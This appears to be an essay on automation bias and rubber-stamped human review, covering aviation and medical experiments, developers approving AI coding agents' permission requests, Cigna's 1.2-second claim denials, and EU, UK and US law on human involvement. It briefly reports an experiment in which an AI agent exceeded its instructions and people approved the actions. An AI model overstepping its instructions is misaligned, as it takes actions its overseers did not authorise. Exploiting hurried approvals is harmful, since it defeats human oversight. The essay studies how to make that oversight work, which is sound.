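Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "complacency" is a folk model, an everyday word that renames a failure and is then treated as its explanation. An investigator sees that the crew missed a warning light, concludes that they were complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason they missed it, so no evidence could count against the explanation.

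That criticism is fair to make of many accident reports, and of a manager who writes "attendant complacent" after a theft, but it applies less well to the experiments, where researchers can measure attention separately from the miss. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers and found that those who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked at the radar display less. A review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), therefore treats complacency as a matter of where attention goes when tasks compete for it. It found the effect in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

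The name "complacency" still affects what people do about the problem. A manager who sees it as a character flaw will look for a better attendant, while one who sees it as divided attention will look at the attendant's list of jobs.

### Following wrong advice

A supervisor can also look at the right information and still do what the machine recommends. Automation bias means following wrong machine advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). Errors of omission overlap with complacency, and the 2010 review treats automation bias and complacency as different results of similar lapses in attention. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate them by what the machine does: wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice reveals complacency.

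Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students flew a simple simulator and had to respond to events on their gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced the events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid responded to 59% of those events, while students without it responded to 97%. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

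Those percentages show that having correct information on the same screen wasn't enough to prevent errors. They cover only the occasions when the aid failed, so they don't show that the students would have been better off without it.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had already found that airline pilots, as well as students, can trust a simulator too much. When the simulator displayed a false engine-fire message that other instruments did not support, every pilot who received it shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that had not been there.

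Experiments with doctors have given similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

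| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because some of it comes from the help that right ones gave. Still, radiologists in a clinic where the software is wrong less often than 12 times in 40 would have less reason to doubt it.

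*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that compared correct and wrong advice with no advice. Correct advice made them about ten times as likely to decide correctly (presumably this refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold). Wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify.

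The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, calls the evidence on automation bias from AI tools early. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of effort matters for any check where staff can approve with one click but must fill in a form to reject.

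### Professionals who aren't swayed

Not every study finds that people lean on the machine. Christopher Wickens and others have compared automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. Automation helps while it is right, but the more it does, the more it hurts when it fails. Wickens (2021) calls this the lumberjack analogy in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a full control-room simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). They suspected that results from students doing unfamiliar tasks don't carry over to trained crews. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test of the analogy, and the disagreement remains. Settling it would take more studies of real crews facing real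 automation failures, and such studies are expensive.

Judges seem even less influenced by machines. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai and colleagues (2023) described a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received risk scores for a randomly chosen group of arrested people. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia often set aside risk scores in sentencing, for instance by treating young defendants more leniently than the scores implied.

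There is similar evidence from medicine. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which some specialists had help from a chatbot built on a large language model. If they had copied its assessments, their notes should have differed from those of specialists without it. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier trial in which GPT-4 did well by itself but did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of physicians who had access to it, apparently because they ignored its good advice.

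But none of this shows that professionals catch a machine's mistakes. A judge who ignores every score will ignore the wrong ones too, without having detected any errors. The chatbot trial tested for a general change in the notes and included no deliberately wrong assessments. If the chatbot mostly agreed with what the specialists would have concluded anyway, copying would have been hard to detect. When researchers supply wrong advice, they often find that it affects doctors. The copilot study reports a sign of overreliance, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnostic reasoning followed a language model even where it was wrong.

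The settings also differ in ways that could explain much of the conflict. A judge reads the file and hears the lawyers whether or not there is a score, and a specialist examines the patient, so both have formed a view, or can form one, by the time the advice matters. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw the suggestion together with the image, and someone reviewing an AI label has no reason to look closely except to check it. A manager who receives a face match on a phone is more like the label reviewer than the judge.

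### How reliable an aid has to be

If people follow an aid when it is wrong, a bad enough aid must do more harm than good. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled experiments that compared people using an imperfect aid with people who had none. They estimated that aids stopped helping below about 70% reliability, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points (56% to 84%).

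Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more rigorously for the US Federal Aviation Administration. From 12 studies, they estimated a break-even point of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. These intervals are too wide to justify quoting 70% as a specification, as designers often do, and an aid that is right 60% of the time might or might not help.

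A poor aid can make people perform worse because they don't always ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite findings that people may keep relying on an aid whose reliability has dropped below about 75%, even where they would do better without it.

Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly stays silent, which makes the figure easy to misuse. Rein and colleagues tested whether a program that warns controllers of conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead was good enough to put on the radar screen. When they counted many correct silences, the program's reliability was well above the break-even point. When they counted none, it was below the bottom of the interval.

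A till would have the same problem. The bagging scale from the earlier example was right in 9,460 of 10,000 transactions, counting those it correctly left unflagged. That is a reliability of 94.6%, although only 23% of its flags were right. A scale that never flagged anything would score 98%. So a supplier who says that a detector is "well above the 70% threshold" has told the shop almost nothing. Applying the threshold to precision instead wouldn't fix the rule, because Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between precision and benefit to the user.

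In the experiments that Wickens and Dixon used, people knew that the aid made mistakes and could see all the raw information for themselves. Many shops lack these conditions, and the break-even point may be lower for attendants, who can't see the raw information.

Two aids with the same reliability may also affect people differently if their mix of errors differs. Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots an alert that was right 75% of the time, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses in one experiment and four false alarms for every miss in the next. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. That is hard to reconcile with the joystick experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which many false alarms left students worse off than no alarm at all. To find out which mix of errors suits a particular job, a designer will have to test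 different mixes on people who do that job.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

Since 2025, many software developers have become supervisors of AI coding agents, which are usually right. These programs carry out a task in many steps, editing files and running commands, and often stop to ask the developer for permission before a step that might do harm. As with a face match, the developer is asked to confirm what the machine proposes. But as at a blocked till, work stops until they answer, so they have a strong reason to answer quickly.

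They nearly always answer yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share of permission requests that users of its coding agent approve at 97%, and an earlier figure from the company was 93%. Like a doctor's override rate, that figure proves little by itself, because most requests are for routine commands. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent put to them before starting work. They are evidently willing to refuse, at least when they are judging a whole approach and not one command out of hundreds. (A rejected plan needn't have been dangerous. The developer may just have wanted it done another way.)

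To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, but the testers didn't know that. Only 143 (13.6%) refused.

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they refused about 5%, hardly more than the 3% of requests that ordinary users refuse. This looks like a vigilance decrement, though testers who get through 50 requests may also be the ones who click fastest. Fading attention can explain only a small part of the failure, because five out of six testers who met the command early approved it too. The main cause seems to be that testers expected requests to be harmless, even before they had time to get tired.

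Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated reviewer that replaces most of the requests, so it had a reason to want human review to look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files to lose. Real developers may do better, but they would have to catch about four times as many such commands as the testers did to catch even half of them.

Developers' own accounts are only slightly more favourable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that close reading defeated the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click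 something".

They did try to be selective about what they checked closely. About 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. This is sensible if dangerous requests look unusual, but it fails when a harmful command resembles the harmless ones before it. In an experiment by Yan, cited by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, and most of the actions in which the agent exceeded its instructions went ahead because a person had approved them.

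People who check one part of their work carefully may still approve another part without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of action by AI agents, such as reading sensitive files or changing a live system. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them, and 67% among the rest. That difference could easily be chance. Reading the code afterwards won't reveal that the agent deleted a backup or opened a file of passwords.

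Developers who knew about the danger didn't report closer review either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users probably hear of more incidents and also get more approval requests, but the gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on systems where a failure could injure somebody also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These findings are correlations in answers from volunteers, many of whom were paid a few dollars, and they don't establish causes.

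As users gain experience with Claude Code, they let it run without asking permission more often, but they also interrupt it more. According to Anthropic data from February 2026, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run this way in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

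Moray and Inagaki would probably have called this sensible. The users have learned that individual requests are rarely worth reading, so they watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This kind of supervision is itself tiring. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding.

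But more interruptions don't necessarily mean more protection. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in, 65% said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% that it had changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An agent that misunderstands the task leaves evidence on the screen for several minutes, so its user has time to notice. A destructive command may finish in under a second, so a developer who relies on watching has to see it and react before it runs.

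## Making an approval a real decision

Rubber-stamping means approving something without a judgement that could have led to rejection. A developer who approves a destructive command without reading it, for example, leaves a record of consent without having made a decision. Inattention is one cause, but an employer can also set up the job so that even an alert and sceptical reviewer has little choice except to approve.

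### What a reviewer needs

An approval is a judgement only if the reviewer has evidence beyond the machine's output, time to look at it, the competence to understand it, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a similar list in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The paper describes a dozen mistaken assumptions about oversight and illustrates how checks can fail, mostly with well-known cases. Those cases can't be used to estimate how often checks fail.

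A reviewer without evidence has no grounds for disagreeing with the system. If a manager's phone shows only a banned person's name and the word "match", the manager has nothing to compare and could only refuse arbitrarily. Even a manager who distrusts the system would find it easier to defend approving the match.

Giving reviewers the full file doesn't help if they have no time to read it. The Supervisor describes social media moderators who have seconds to judge each flagged post. Reviewers who must decide before they finish reading have to guess, and the machine's suggestion is usually the best guess available.

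Police officers and judges in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of serious violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. A judge who knows the law and the case thoroughly may still not know when such scores tend to be wrong.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. An adviser in one of those offices who spotted a mistake might still have to approve it.

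Performance targets can penalize staff for refusing approval, even if nobody reprimands them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to review automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits. Their targets were based on the number of notices issued, so every careful review put them further behind. Hindsight adds to the pressure, because employees who follow a wrong recommendation can blame the system, but overriding a correct one is their own mistake.

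Employees may also follow their employer's wishes without being told to. The Supervisor cites experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals. Participants making hiring and lending decisions were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

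### Why a high approval rate isn't proof

An outside audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like a doctor's override rate, that figure alone can't show whether anybody was paying attention.

Adding a figure for accuracy may not settle the matter either. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, although its precision is only 18%. Suppose the system assesses 1,000 prisoners and rates 100 of them as likely to reoffend. At that precision, 82 of the 100 don't. Staff changed only 32 assessments in all, so they must have let at least 50 of those 82 ratings stand. But if the system gave only 30 prisoners that rating, about 25 of the ratings would be wrong, and staff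 could have corrected every one while still agreeing 96.8% of the time. (A "high risk" rating can also be reasonable for somebody who never reoffends, if an 18% chance is well above average.)

Regulators have nevertheless treated frequent agreement as a warning sign. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites European and British guidance under which a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. A limit on agreement would be a bad target, because a shop could meet it by telling managers to reject every tenth face match, regardless of who was in the picture.

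The time a reviewer spends on each case can be better evidence of whether they considered it. A long review may still be careless, but a reviewer who approves a case in one second can't have read the medical file.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In many American states, a health insurer must have a doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check claims for some cheaper tests and treatments against a list of procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. According to former employees, claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

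That is about 100 hours of work. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. At five minutes each, those claims would have kept more than 30 doctors busy full-time for the two months, so Cigna hadn't staffed the job for reading files.

The reviewers were qualified doctors, but they lacked evidence and time. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. The reviewers also received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

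Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, explained that a proper review could cost more than a small claim was worth, so Cigna had often just paid. In 2014, for example, it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test. Cigna officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added it. The required doctor's review had protected patients with small claims because it was expensive, and letting doctors sign denials in batches removed that expense.

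Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. In a later statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company said that PxDx uses no AI or algorithm, that the review happens only after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra when it denies a claim.

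The main complaint stands even though the system didn't use AI, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a lookup table's output as easily as a neural network's. Muney's other defence is stronger. He said the list merely identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor has little to add, and the insurer could openly automate the denial. But a doctor signed Cigna's letter telling one patient, Nick van Terheyden, that his $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary". Patients who receive such a letter will assume that the doctor considered their case.

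The test had confirmed that van Terheyden lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer reversed the denial seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. One reversal can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. The number of successful appeals wouldn't show it either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

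Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss the case. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the patients amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Three plaintiffs also lacked standing because PxDx hadn't processed their insurance claims. The claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty could go ahead, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

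The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors kept this promise because they controlled PxDx. Drozd replied that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His ruling interprets those plans and doesn't set a general standard for human review. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

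The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed one more plaintiff, leaving two. Later that month, in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties said that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and asked that the patients have until 29 October to request to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

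### When a human check makes a bad system acceptable

Green's objection covers more than badly run checks like this one. He collected 41 official documents from several countries, including laws, bills and guidance papers, on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

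Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can get round the first by adding a token reviewer. The second depends on people using their discretion well, but Green cites studies in which they mostly overrode algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. The third usually involves explaining the algorithm to the reviewer, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

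Green also concludes from this that requiring human oversight can do harm. The requirement reassures the public about a system that nobody should be using, so the agency feels less pressure to fix or abandon it. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, he says, they should improve it or stop using it.

His best example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it relied on judges' discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But there is no reason to have a score that may be used only when it changes nothing, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries still apply.

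Most of Green's evidence is about predictions that the reviewer has no obvious way to check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. It applies less to an attendant who can look in the bag. Green also notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child abuse overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He argues that oversight rules make people accept bad systems, but he doesn't measure the effect.

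An experiment in *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) offers some support for that last point. The researchers asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American teenagers had done in a maths test. For each teenager, participants saw nine facts, such as the family's social status and the teenager's favourite subject. They could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and participants knew that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles.

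Participants who couldn't adjust the model's estimate chose to use the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model about seven percentage points more often and felt more confident in their predictions. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles compared with 17.4 for the first group.

Participants changed 63% of the estimates they were free to adjust, so rubber-stamping didn't cause the loss. They were slightly less likely to change an estimate when it was badly wrong (60%) than when it was nearly right (64%), and they made smaller changes to the badly wrong ones. How often people intervene therefore doesn't prove whether their judgement is good or bad.

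The loss of accuracy is small, about 3%, and the set-up gave participants little chance of improving on the model. They had only the nine facts that the model had already used, received no feedback, and mostly had no experience of American schools. Nothing on the screen could have shown them that a teenager with an unpromising profile had done brilliantly. Sele and Chugunova suggest that experts might do better or, if they trust their own opinion too much, worse. The experiment also measured a preference for one adviser over another, which differs from a government's decision to adopt an algorithm. Still, letting people intervene made the model more popular without improving the results, which is roughly what Green fears.

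### Who gets the blame

A human check also changes who is held responsible for a failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person takes the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge for the water level in the core. Operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident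 began, and had kept the reactor running.

Elish objects that the blame stopped with the operators when the designers and managers had more power to prevent the accident, though she doesn't claim that the operators did everything right. Green describes the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false face match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the officers. The chief said that the investigation had failed, not the face recognition, although he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but somebody else had decided to give them such an unreliable tool.

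A shop manager who ejects the wrong customer after a false match could easily end up in the same position. The vendor can say that its system only suggests matches, and the retailer can say that the manager confirmed this one. To judge whether the manager deserves the blame, one can check which of the five conditions the retailer had provided. A manager who had two clear photographs, proper training and freedom to say no deserves some of it, but if the manager had a small picture and an instruction to act at once, nearly all of the blame belongs to whoever designed the procedure.

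### What human review is still good for

None of this justifies removing people altogether, and Green doesn't propose it. He wants an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that any human check works, and to win public approval before switching it on. Public approval isn't practical for a shop's tills, but the shop can still ask for evidence that the human check works.

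Appeals are valuable because they bring in information the machine never had. A customer can show a receipt, and van Terheyden's independent reviewer had his medical record. But an appeal comes after the harm and helps only those who know about it and persist. It also needs a reviewer who can reach a different decision. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to another doctor, who gave the same answer.

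People who lose money or a job through an automated decision also have a reasonable claim to an explanation from somebody who can be questioned and can put things right. This is a reason to have a named person even where that person is no more accurate than the machine. The named person should have power over the system, though. Otherwise they become what Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

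Reviewers can also catch gross errors. A manager doesn't need to be better than the software at comparing faces to notice that it has matched a teenager to a man of sixty. The badly wrong estimates in Sele and Chugunova's experiment went unnoticed because they didn't look wrong. Even a reviewer of modest ability is useful when a bad error would look absurd to someone with a little more information, provided the reviewer actually checks.

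### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, it applies when a decision is about an individual, is solely automated, and has legal effects or significantly affects the person. Such decisions are allowed only in certain cases, such as with explicit consent, and the person can then usually ask for human intervention. Under the regulators' guidance that Green cites, the article still applies if the human involvement is only a token gesture.

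In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender chooses whether to grant the loan. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

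The judgment is therefore based on how much the outcome depends on the machine, not on whether the reviewer paid attention. A bank clerk might study every application closely and still follow every score. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness but could be fairly good evidence of such dependence.

Britain has rewritten its version of the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, which describes the old article as essentially a default ban on such decisions. The new law generally permits them with safeguards but keeps tighter restrictions for sensitive data, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and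 obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't specify how long a review must take or what evidence would make involvement meaningful, though ministers can issue regulations on what counts.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates the design of the system. Suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems must build them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard their output and stop them. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for public authorities such as the police. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them,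 until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as face identification and hiring, so a company should check the amended Act for the date in force.

The United States has no single equivalent. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026) surveyed state laws and bills up to August 2026 and found that they differ widely in what they require of the person. Virginia requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions, which a signature might satisfy. Washington passed a law requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. Texas banned the use of algorithms to deny such benefits.

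Several California bills come closer to meeting the conditions for a real decision. One would make employers gather independent evidence about a worker before acting on an algorithm's recommendation to fire them. Another would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model, and an earlier draft would also have banned performance measures that push workers to accept the model's advice. A third would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, which directly addresses Elish's problem. Khan warns that under the weakest laws, even a cursory review can be enough to avoid the requirements.

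### Which shop decisions the law reaches

The GDPR and the British Act both apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which excludes most decisions at a till. The table gives a plausible reading for cases where no person is meaningfully involved. Courts have not settled most of these questions for shops.

| Decision | Do the rules on automated decisions apply? | Reason |
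|---|---|---|
| A weight alert stops the till | No | The customer waits a minute or two |
| A customer without proof of age can't buy wine | Probably not | The customer loses one purchase and can come back with a document |
| A face match gets somebody barred from a shop | Plausibly | The person may lose access to food or medicine, and staff treat them as a thief |
| Instalment credit refused at the checkout | Yes | The GDPR itself gives refusal of online credit as an example |
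| Till records get a cashier dismissed | Yes | The person loses a job |

Being barred from every branch of a chain, or from the only pharmacy in a small town, is much more serious than being barred from one of six nearby supermarkets, so the answer may depend on how widely shops share the list.

When the match is correct, a retailer can fairly argue that a person made the important decision, since a member of staff put the shoplifter on the list after watching the theft on video. But nobody decided to ban a shopper who only looks like the shoplifter. That shopper's ban depends entirely on the match and the manager's confirmation, so if the manager confirms every match, the software has effectively made the decision alone.

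Face matching also uses biometric data, which British law treats as sensitive, so a shop in Britain can't rely on the new general permission for automated decisions. Unless one of the law's narrow exceptions applies, a manager must be meaningfully involved in the decision. A manager who has ten seconds, a blurred picture and orders to act on every alert probably doesn't meet that standard.

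## Designing the review step

A manager may have good evidence, enough time and full authority to refuse, and still approve a wrong face match because the word "match" appeared first on the screen. The information shown first, the reasons given with it and the number of taps needed to refuse can all influence the decision, and changing them costs a retailer less than hiring staff. Most experiments on these design choices involve doctors or people working with AI tools, so their percentages won't apply at a till.

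### What the reviewer sees first

People who know the machine's answer tend to look for evidence that supports it. One remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested whether the timing of an AI system's suggestion affects how well people judge pictures of skin. 623 members of the public judged whether moles were cancerous, and 153 primary care doctors named skin diseases. Some answered before seeing the suggestion, while others saw it together with the picture. When the suggestion was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they had seen it before their first answer. Everyone answered twice for each picture, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the difference. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022)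 describes an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues with much the same result.

Recording a judgement first gives little protection to people who know almost nothing about the subject. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, with two possible answers per question, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. People answered, questioned a language model that they knew was usually right, and then answered again. They were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. Copying the model's answers would have scored 75%. Each person had one question on which the model was wrong, and only 72 of the 192 got that question right, fewer than the 96 expected from guessing.

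Half of these people also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This helped them when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and that difference could be due to chance. The probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate than the others'. Reading two arguments takes time, so this method suits a decision to dismiss somebody better than a decision to clear a stalled till.

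Asking reviewers for a full judgement before they see the machine's answer can also use up most of the time the machine was meant to save. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that makes reviewers finish their own evaluation before it displays the AI's, then highlights the differences. For a face match, a quicker version would show the manager two photographs and ask them to tap "same person", "different people" or "can't tell".

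A designer can also withhold the machine's answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 53% of the time when they saw its predictions and 62% of the time when the system withheld doubtful ones. False positives fell from 44% to 21%. Missed diagnoses stayed at about 45% on these cases, though the study reports an increase in them as the method's drawback. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.

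### Whether to give reasons

In several experiments, giving people written reasons for a system's answer mainly made them more likely to accept it, even though a bad argument should be easier to spot than a bad answer.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a study led from Harvard Business School and run inside a real competition for ideas to improve global health. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries, with about two and a half minutes for each. Depending on the condition, they worked without AI, saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or saw the recommendation with written reasons.

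| How often evaluators' decisions agreed with the AI's | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries the AI would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries the AI would reject | 38% | 60% | 65% |

Most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. When the AI rejected an entry on a matter of opinion, a recommendation without reasons lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and one with reasons lowered it by 32. When the rejection rested on facts, adding reasons made no significant difference. An evaluator can check a factual reason against the entry but can't check a fluent opinion that way. Experts were swayed about as much as everyone else.

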